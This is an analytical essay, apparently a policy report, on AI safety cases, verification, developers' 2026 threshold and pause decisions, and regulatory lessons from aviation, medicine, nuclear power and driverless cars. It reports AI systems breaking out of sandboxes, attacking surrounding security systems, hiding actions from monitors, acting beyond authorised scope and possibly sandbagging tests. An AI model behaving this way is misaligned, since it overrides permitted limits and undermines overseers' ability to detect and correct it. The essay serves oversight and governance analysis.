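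Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds, beginning with a total inability to cause a catastrophe. Larch's developer might make a smaller argument of this kind. Its claim is that Larch, with a listed set of tools and 100 million tokens per attempt, cannot break into a hardened network without human help. The argument has three premises:

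1. Every way into a hardened network requires finding an unknown flaw in its software.
2. Larch cannot find such flaws.
3. The tests brought out Larch's full ability.

In the developer's tests, Larch failed in all 20 attempts to break into a whole practice network, so its true success rate could be as high as 14%. It also failed in all 300 attempts to find an unknown flaw, so its true success rate at that step could be as high as 1%. The second test is easier to repeat, so the developer can collect much more evidence from it, but that evidence applies to break-ins only if the first premise is true.

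A reviewer looks for defeaters and reports back:

| Possible defeater | How the reviewer looks for it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Larch has a way in that needs no unknown flaw | Searches the logs of earlier tests | Larch once entered an outside server by guessing a password |
| Larch deliberately underperformed | Trains a copy further on similar tasks and watches for a sudden jump in its scores | No jump, though this does not rule it out |
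| The practice networks are harder to attack than real ones | Compares them with customers' networks | Two of ten customers have weaker defences |
| Someone gives Larch better tools | Asks how the developer will know | The developer has no plan for repeating the tests |

The first finding refutes the first premise. The developer could limit the claim to networks where a password alone is not enough to get in, but the safety case would then protect fewer people. It could instead drop the inability claim and argue that its controls are strong enough, which is another of the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues discuss. The last finding means that even a corrected case would need an expiry date.

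A safety case with no visible gap still leaves doubt. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of three premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%. The 95% is itself one reviewer's opinion, and another competent reviewer might say 80%.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. Ideally, the documentation would qualify as a safety case. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

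Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review would work. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a written dissent, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. The company must have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security vulnerability. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

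The dissent is a search for defeaters, and the automatic pause sets in advance what happens when people are slow to respond. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the proposal's reliance on lists of known problems. He also wants a model's attempt at something forbidden to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

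By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with outside assessors to complement them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models work against their developers:

- training did not reward subversion;
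- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan sabotage without leaving readable signs. Apollo's assessment of the fourth claim therefore deserves the closest attention.

### Checking facts about development

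OpenAI made a broader proposal on 30 November, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To help define the thresholds, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. For N tokens, it is

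perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Cryptography and specialised hardware could eventually let outsiders verify such figures. A cryptographic hash turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single model weight changes the fingerprint. A chip with suitable security features could sign a record stating that a model with one fingerprint, given a text with another, produced a certain perplexity. An outsider could check the record without seeing the weights. The same method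 could show a hospital that it was using the model that testers had examined rather than a version with its refusals removed. This check would not cover the hospital's tools or system prompt unless the record included them too.

An inspector could check training compute by comparing a developer's declaration with physical measurements. Suppose Larch's developer has 10,000 chips that average 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each. Training Larch, at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take about 174 days. If power meters show the chips working at full load for 250 days, they could have done another 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the other 76 days, enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold. If the developer says it spent those days serving customers, the inspector could test this by re-running a sample of the work on trusted machines and comparing the results.

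*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways for countries to make such checks. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical checks until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but they depend on someone being willing to talk. Sensors in known data centres cannot detect a hidden one, so whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies would still be needed once the technology worked.

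Even perfect checks of this kind would establish only how a developer built or ran a model. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a compute limit or a test score would still leave a separate analysis to do, of whether the rule addressed the danger. Perplexity has this weakness, since two models with the same verified score could differ greatly in what they can do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

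### What someone could certify

For Larch, the methods would support quite different statements:

| Method | What a checker could sign | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The gateway program never sends more than 1 gigabyte a day | Whether all data passes through it, and whether 1 gigabyte is a low enough limit |
| Guaranteed safe AI, if researchers can build it | Under this world model, the chance of violating this specification is below a stated figure | Whether the world model is accurate and the specification captures the harm |
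| Safety case | Reviewers found no unanswered objection to this argument by this date | How well they searched, and how much remaining doubt is acceptable |
| Hardware and cryptographic checks | This is the model that the testers examined, and its training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations | Whether a model with those test results and that training is dangerous |

Two competent checkers should agree about a proof or a fingerprint, and either could find the other's mistake by repeating the work. But they could disagree in good faith about whether a safety case is good enough. A law that requires safety cases must therefore specify who decides whether to accept one and what happens to the model while reviewers disagree.

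## What have developers done when their models reached the boundary?

So far, developers have decided for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide this in 2026, and what they did is some of the best evidence on whether a limit fixed in advance binds a company better than a judgement made at the time.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports,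 which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, for a total of about 3%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%. But if the other two respond by taking more risks, and their chances rise to 1.5% each, the total is back to about 3%. The argument therefore depends on a prediction that rivals would take more risks, which is difficult to test without pausing.

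One objection is that competition was the reason for wanting a promise. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, so a promise matters most when a rival is close, which is when Anthropic's no longer applies. The escape clause that Painter described in the original proposal at least required a developer to alert the authorities.

Anyone can confirm the change by comparing the two versions. It is much harder to confirm whether Anthropic has a significant lead, since that depends partly on models its rivals have not released. Anthropic did not break its old promise, but the promise was binding only until the company chose to withdraw it.

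### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's commitment to have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model still applied when Astra approached the limit. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them before the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this wording is too vague because "sufficiently minimizing the risk" could describe what is required at any level of danger.

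OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" verdict on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthening protection of the model's weights, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release.

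The Hugging Face break-in had already led OpenAI to pause some training that summer, so the threshold does not explain everything the company did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes it possible to separate some effects of the break-in from those of the threshold. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. The threshold finding on Astra led it to extend the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. If the monitored work used 50,000 chips, the monitors would need about another 10,000.

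When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

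OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI planned to extend access later to people doing defensive work.

OpenAI had decided that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it published some of its evidence. In a set of tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its report on Astra to say more about the limits of such results, including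 that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Outsiders can now confirm much about Astra's abilities, since AISI later watched it take over the simulated company in Zero Energy. Confirming that the safeguards work is harder. AISI found a universal jailbreak for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, with only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Apollo's three-day test of Astra did not settle the question either.

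Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, which assesses these risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work three times between July and October:

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Its stated basis for restarting | Outside check of the decision |
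|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in | Better-protected research environments and wider monitoring | None named |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | None named |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | AI agents had tried to break out, and engineers had fixed the flaws they found | None named |

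The third pause followed the September incident in which an agent reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded with new offline training environments, described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and had teams of its own agents attack them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that these agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had found.

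This was a serious test, and OpenAI disclosed embarrassing results. But The Tribune quotes a narrow conclusion, that OpenAI had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. There could still be a difficult way that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would detect only after an agent had used it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so outsiders had little opportunity to question the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw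 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that METR, an outside assessor, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR will be able to examine copies of the model from different stages of training, along with monitoring records. It can choose its priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give it, but the agreement gives it no vote on whether a run should start.

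Anthropic also interrupted its work after discovering that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Here too, Anthropic itself chose what to stop and for how long.

### A release that OpenAI gave up

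In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning it sometimes did things its instructions did not permit.

The limit in this case concerned the model's propensities. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it had said that models with such hacking ability needed protections against their own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious customers. It also promised "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". The promise included no numerical threshold, so OpenAI could have declared a modest failure rate acceptable and released the model.

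Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the test results, but this matters less than it would if they were favourable. A developer has an obvious reason to exaggerate the safety of a model it wants to sell, and much less reason to invent a fault that blocks its release. The shelving is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can change a commercial decision, but little evidence about how many other models should have failed.

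### How much the policies promise

Stelling and colleagues had already found that the companies' policies left many of these decisions open. They scored each of the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

To separate unreasonable standards from weak policies, Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing policy on every criterion:

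| Part of risk management | Median company | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Appointing an internal auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving one. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues conclude that mechanisms for independent oversight are largely absent, and that the policies' vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

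Many policies say that a company "may consider" a major step such as pausing, and a company cannot break a promise to consider something. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer with a precise policy may face more legal risk than one with a vague policy, which gives developers a reason to keep their policies vague.

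The scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A company with a low score could still behave well. Companies can also change their policies after being scored, as Anthropic did within months of coming first.

### Did the limits bind?

One reading of these events is that the boundaries worked. OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure of the model's abilities, accepted heavy monitoring costs, and withheld its strongest hacking features from most customers. OpenAI would probably have done some of this after the Hugging Face break-in anyway, but it added the extra controls on Astra directly because of where the model stood relative to a threshold OpenAI first published in 2023.

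The other reading is that the boundaries failed because the companies interpreted, changed and enforced them alone. The main evidence for this is how the restrictions ended. OpenAI's framework stated in some detail which abilities would make a model Critical, so ignoring Astra's results would have been awkward. The framework had no equally definite test for when safeguards were sufficient. Each time, OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient, and outsiders learned of the decision when it was announced or weeks afterwards.

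Both readings are partly right, because the limits influenced when OpenAI slowed down but had much less effect on when it could speed up again. Slowing down is still useful, since a company that stops to look for problems may find some, as OpenAI did in September. But the delays lasted only days or weeks, and even the shelved model had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. Anthropic withdrew its old promise, which could have stopped its development for as long as the safeguards took to build. There is no example yet of a developer keeping a voluntary limit that would have made it fall behind its competitors.

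OpenAI's planned rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will be another test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates the announcement to 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI has good reason to rewrite the framework because Critical is the highest level, so a later model that was far better at hacking would get the same label as Astra. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. No new Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

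Readers of any revised OpenAI framework can check whether a model with Astra's abilities would still need safeguards during development, and whether OpenAI has said what evidence would show that those safeguards are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some earlier commitments without clear justification. A list of changes, with a reason for each, would make it much easier to tell which ones correct mistakes and which ones weaken commitments.

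## How do other safety-critical fields decide that something is safe enough?

OpenAI's framework lacked a clear test for when Astra's safeguards were good enough. Regulators of aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and driverless cars have all had to decide what counts as good enough, and their answers differ.

| Field | What the regulator approves | Standard of proof | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
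| Aviation | An aircraft design, including its software | A catastrophic system failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours; for software, a rigorous development process | Companies report faults, and the regulator can ground the design |
| Medicines | A product for a stated use and dose | Controlled trials showing that it works and that the benefits outweigh the risks | Companies report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw approval |
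| Nuclear power | A particular reactor on a particular site | A safety case, supported by estimates of how likely accidents are | Inspectors visit, and the operator analyses major changes |
| Driverless cars in California | A vehicle for listed roads, areas and conditions | No "unreasonable risk", judged from test miles and a safety case | Companies report crashes, and the regulator can restrict them at once |

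In all four fields the company must supply the evidence, and it can't start selling, flying or generating power until the regulator agrees. Uncertainty therefore counts against the company. A drug company that couldn't rule out a serious danger would not be allowed to sell the drug, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself how to respond to its doubts about Astra.

### Aviation and the billion-hour target

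The aviation target came from the accident record. Airliners were having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that a typical design had about 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The figure of 100 was a guess, but the calculation started from a level of risk that passengers already accepted, and AI has no such record to start from.

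By the rule of three, it takes three billion hours of failure-free running to show that software fails at most once in a billion hours. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than 340 years. Two papers from 1993 explain why this much testing is hard to avoid.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered having separate teams write the same software. Suppose two teams each write a flight-control program that fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens once in 10 billion hours, which meets the target of once in a billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. If one failure in 1,000 affects both programs, the aircraft is in danger once in 100 million hours,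 which is ten times too often. Proving that shared failures are rarer than this would take about as much testing as the second program was supposed to save. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another has the same problem, especially if both models learned from similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead people to expect. Suppose someone has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, λ, and treats every value as equally likely. After the program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

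∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 10,000. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that has gone a month without attacking anyone has an even chance of getting through the next month without doing so. Greater confidence requires another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

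Aviation certifiers judge whether software is safe enough by how engineers develop it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. Engineers must link each part of the code to the requirement it serves. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, suppose a thrust reverser opens only if the wheels are on the ground and either the left or the right switch is on. The tester needs two cases that differ only in whether the wheels are on the ground, with the reverser opening in one and staying shut in the other, and a similar pair for each switch.

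DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires more thorough engineering work as the consequences of failure get worse. It sets no failure rate for software, and certifiers accept the work instead of a measured rate. So even in aviation, judging software safe enough depends on the belief that careful engineering makes failures very rare. Decades of safe flying support that belief, although the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that certification can go wrong.

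Larch's developer could follow DO-178C for the upload gateway, which is ordinary software, but not for Larch's weights, because nobody knows which requirement, if any, a particular weight serves. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty as AI enters aircraft. Kierans and colleagues describe a European plan that requires such AI to be understandable and to let people intervene, and an American plan that treats AI as a tool rather than an autonomous entity. Both would be hard to apply to an agent that works alone for hours.

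### Medicines and stated uses

A drug company usually tries a new medicine on a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose, then on a few hundred patients, and then on thousands. More people face the risk only after earlier results have reduced uncertainty. In the large trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the medicine or a comparison treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless medicine has a one-in-40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, it has a one-in-1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones.

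The regulator then approves the medicine for a stated use. It can weigh the benefits against the risks because it knows who will take the medicine, how much they will take, and for what illness. A verifier applying the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk would not know who will use a general-purpose model, how much they will use it, or for what purpose. The patient also usually receives both the benefit and the side effects, and can refuse treatment. The owner of a server that Larch breaks into cannot refuse and may get no benefit.

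Drug trials often miss rare side effects. If a medicine seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no cases will occur in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. If a million people then take it, about 100 will suffer the harm. Companies and doctors therefore have to keep watching for side effects after approval. This works best when the side effect is a condition that few people would otherwise get. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a long trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the painkiller. If an AI model made online fraud slightly more common, individual reports of fraud would also be unlikely to reveal the increase.

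A randomised trial, like those used for medicines, could work for an AI product with a narrow job. A hospital could randomly choose which wards use Larch to summarise patients' records, and count the errors in each group. The result would apply only to that job, but customers could also use Larch to write software, teach chemistry or negotiate contracts. Doctors can prescribe an approved medicine for purposes the regulator never considered, and almost all uses of a general-purpose model would be of that kind. A medicine's chemistry also stays the same after the trial, while a developer may update a model every few months and a customer can change its behaviour in an afternoon by connecting new tools.

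### Nuclear power and the missing scenario

In Britain, the company that operates a reactor writes the safety case, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. The operator must review the case at least every ten years. Much of the evidence comes from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers follow possible accidents step by step and multiply the probabilities of each step.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of losing all power is

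0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. This compares well with the one-in-10,000 yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core that American regulators use as a goal. But now suppose that in one power cut out of 50, the flood that caused the cut also drowns both generators. The yearly chance of losing all power rises to about one in 500, which is 200 times as high. Every number in the original calculation was correct, but the engineers had left out a scenario.

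Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. The omission was partly institutional. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted even though procedures were formally correct. An AI developer could similarly complete every section of a safety case but leave out the scenario that would delay its product. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to document how they engage with new risks and why they accept particular trade-offs, as well as whether they followed the rules.

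Nuclear engineers can at least collect figures for many of the steps, since power stations around the world test their generators regularly. AI developers can measure how often a monitor misses a forbidden action, but the rate may change with the next model. Multiplying the rates is also riskier for AI than for generators, which may fail at the worst possible moment but not deliberately. Two monitors that each miss one bad action in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but an agent can keep trying until neither reacts.

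The division of work transfers better to AI. A nuclear operator has to explain why its reactor is safe, and an authority that can refuse permission examines the explanation before the reactor starts. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training also include an explanation and an examination, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether to go ahead.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

Driverless cars are a closer comparison because they also rely on machine learning, get frequent updates, and operate among people who never agreed to take part.

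Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher rate, a fleet would have to drive without a single death for

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

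A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now driven almost the original distance. It reported more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. These are the company's own figures, though Quartz (2026) notes that research on a slightly smaller set of miles was peer-reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so the fleet's injury rate can be compared with that of human drivers long before anyone can be sure about its death rate.

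Even this record covers more than one generation of Waymo's software, so no single version has driven all those miles. According to Quartz, analysts also warn that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

California requires a company to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). For ordinary cars, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires 50,000 test miles at each stage, far fewer than hundreds of millions. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a death would still be consistent with a death rate up to 5,500 times that of human drivers. The miles help find common faults, but they can't settle whether the car is safe enough.

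The rest of the evidence has to come from a safety case. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, requires one that covers AI safety, cybersecurity and how the company runs its fleet. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review it, and approves the service if satisfied that it poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules set no numerical limit for "unreasonable", so the decision is a judgement, as it is in aviation software. Here, though, a public body decides, and the company can lose its permission if that decision turns out to be wrong.

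### Permission withdrawn

California's DMV used this power in November 2026. Waymo had begun carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct their software.

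Despite the corrections, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too.

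The California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways because of how they had driven, although no one had been hurt. A boundary based on actual harm would have let them keep driving there. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo could still operate on surface streets. It could also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A regulator has less reason to hesitate when it can withdraw one permission without shutting down the whole business.

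Waymo's good crash record is consistent with the DMV's finding, because an average over millions of city miles is weak evidence about freeway construction zones. Ordinary test driving can easily miss such a problem. Under the current rules, a company that wants permission to drive on a new type of road has to complete 25,000 more test miles. If a car wrongly entered a construction zone once every 200,000 miles, it would have an 88% chance of completing those test miles without doing so.

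One argument against the order is that passengers who switch to human drivers will have more accidents, if Waymo's figures are right and also apply to freeways. But the people at risk in a construction zone are workers who get nothing from the service, and the DMV can act on an imminent hazard without adding up everyone's gains and losses. The department must also lift the restriction once it is satisfied that Waymo has corrected the problem.

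An announcement of new software is not enough to show that a problem has been fixed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the update. When OpenAI restarted training in October, outsiders had only its word that engineers had fixed the flaws its agents found. Waymo's experience is a good reason to test a repair before relying on it, even when the company making it has a strong safety record.

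### What AI could borrow

Kierans and colleagues describe three views of how far such comparisons should go. Some people think AI developers could adopt the controls of older industries with little change. Others have tried methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found that these reveal hazards but must be combined with continuous monitoring after release. The third view, which Kierans and colleagues favour, is that developers should choose a different method for each kind of harm. The four fields support this view, because the parts that transfer well to AI come from different fields.

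California's permits suggest how a regulator could control an AI agent without first deciding whether it is safe in general. The DMV requires new approval when a company wants to extend what its cars do, and most of the listed changes have a rough equivalent for Larch:

| Change that needs new approval for a car | Possible equivalent for Larch |
|---|---|
| A different type of road | Access to a different kind of system, such as the open internet |
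| A top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher | Many more copies working at once |
| Different days or hours of operation | Longer runs without supervision |
| Removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather | Removal of a filter, or of a person who approves each action |

Larch might begin in an isolated network, then use the internet with a person approving each connection, and later work alone on systems whose owners had agreed. If it entered a server whose owner had not agreed, the regulator could remove its internet access and leave its other permissions unchanged. California makes companies certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside approved conditions. Larch's developer would need an equally firm limit, such as its gateway, because the model might not follow an instruction to stay off the internet.

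California also requires a permit for testing on public roads, since a test car can hit people too. Most proposals for AI focus on the finished product, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test. If the rules for AI treated a test with a possible route to the internet like a car test on a public road, they would have covered that test.

Both fields also need a safe way to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones. California requires companies to explain how a faulty car will come to a controlled stop. An AI agent running on its developer's computers is easier to stop than a car at 65 miles per hour. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can keep running the model, and a regulator has no practical way to withdraw permission.

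### Where the comparison fails

Older fields can also measure how much people are exposed to a risk, in flight hours, patients, reactor-years or miles, but AI has no agreed unit. A "use" of Larch could be a one-line question or a week of unsupervised work on a company's network, so two developers could each report one incident per million uses while running very different risks.

A widely used AI model can accumulate uses much faster than any airliner. At 10 million uses a day, it would reach 900 million in 90 days. If someone could check them all and found no violation, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 300 million on the violation rate. But the public would be the test subjects, and the developer might then replace the model, making much of the evidence obsolete.

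Ordinary cybersecurity is a better guide to dealing with adversaries than any of the four fields. Kierans and colleagues describe a system of continuous monitoring, coordinated reporting of flaws, and a duty on developers to fix them. The approach assumes that some flaws will survive every check, so developers try to repair them before they do much damage. This makes sense for most jailbreaks.

Established fields also began without a complete theory of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that serious accidents often come from unexpected interactions between parts that are each working as intended, and cite Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as examples. Engineers learned a great deal from such accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby think some learning by doing is acceptable for a new technology, but not where a failure would be irreversible. In those cases, they suggest imposing controls in response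 to early warnings and near misses, before a system reaches a critical stage.

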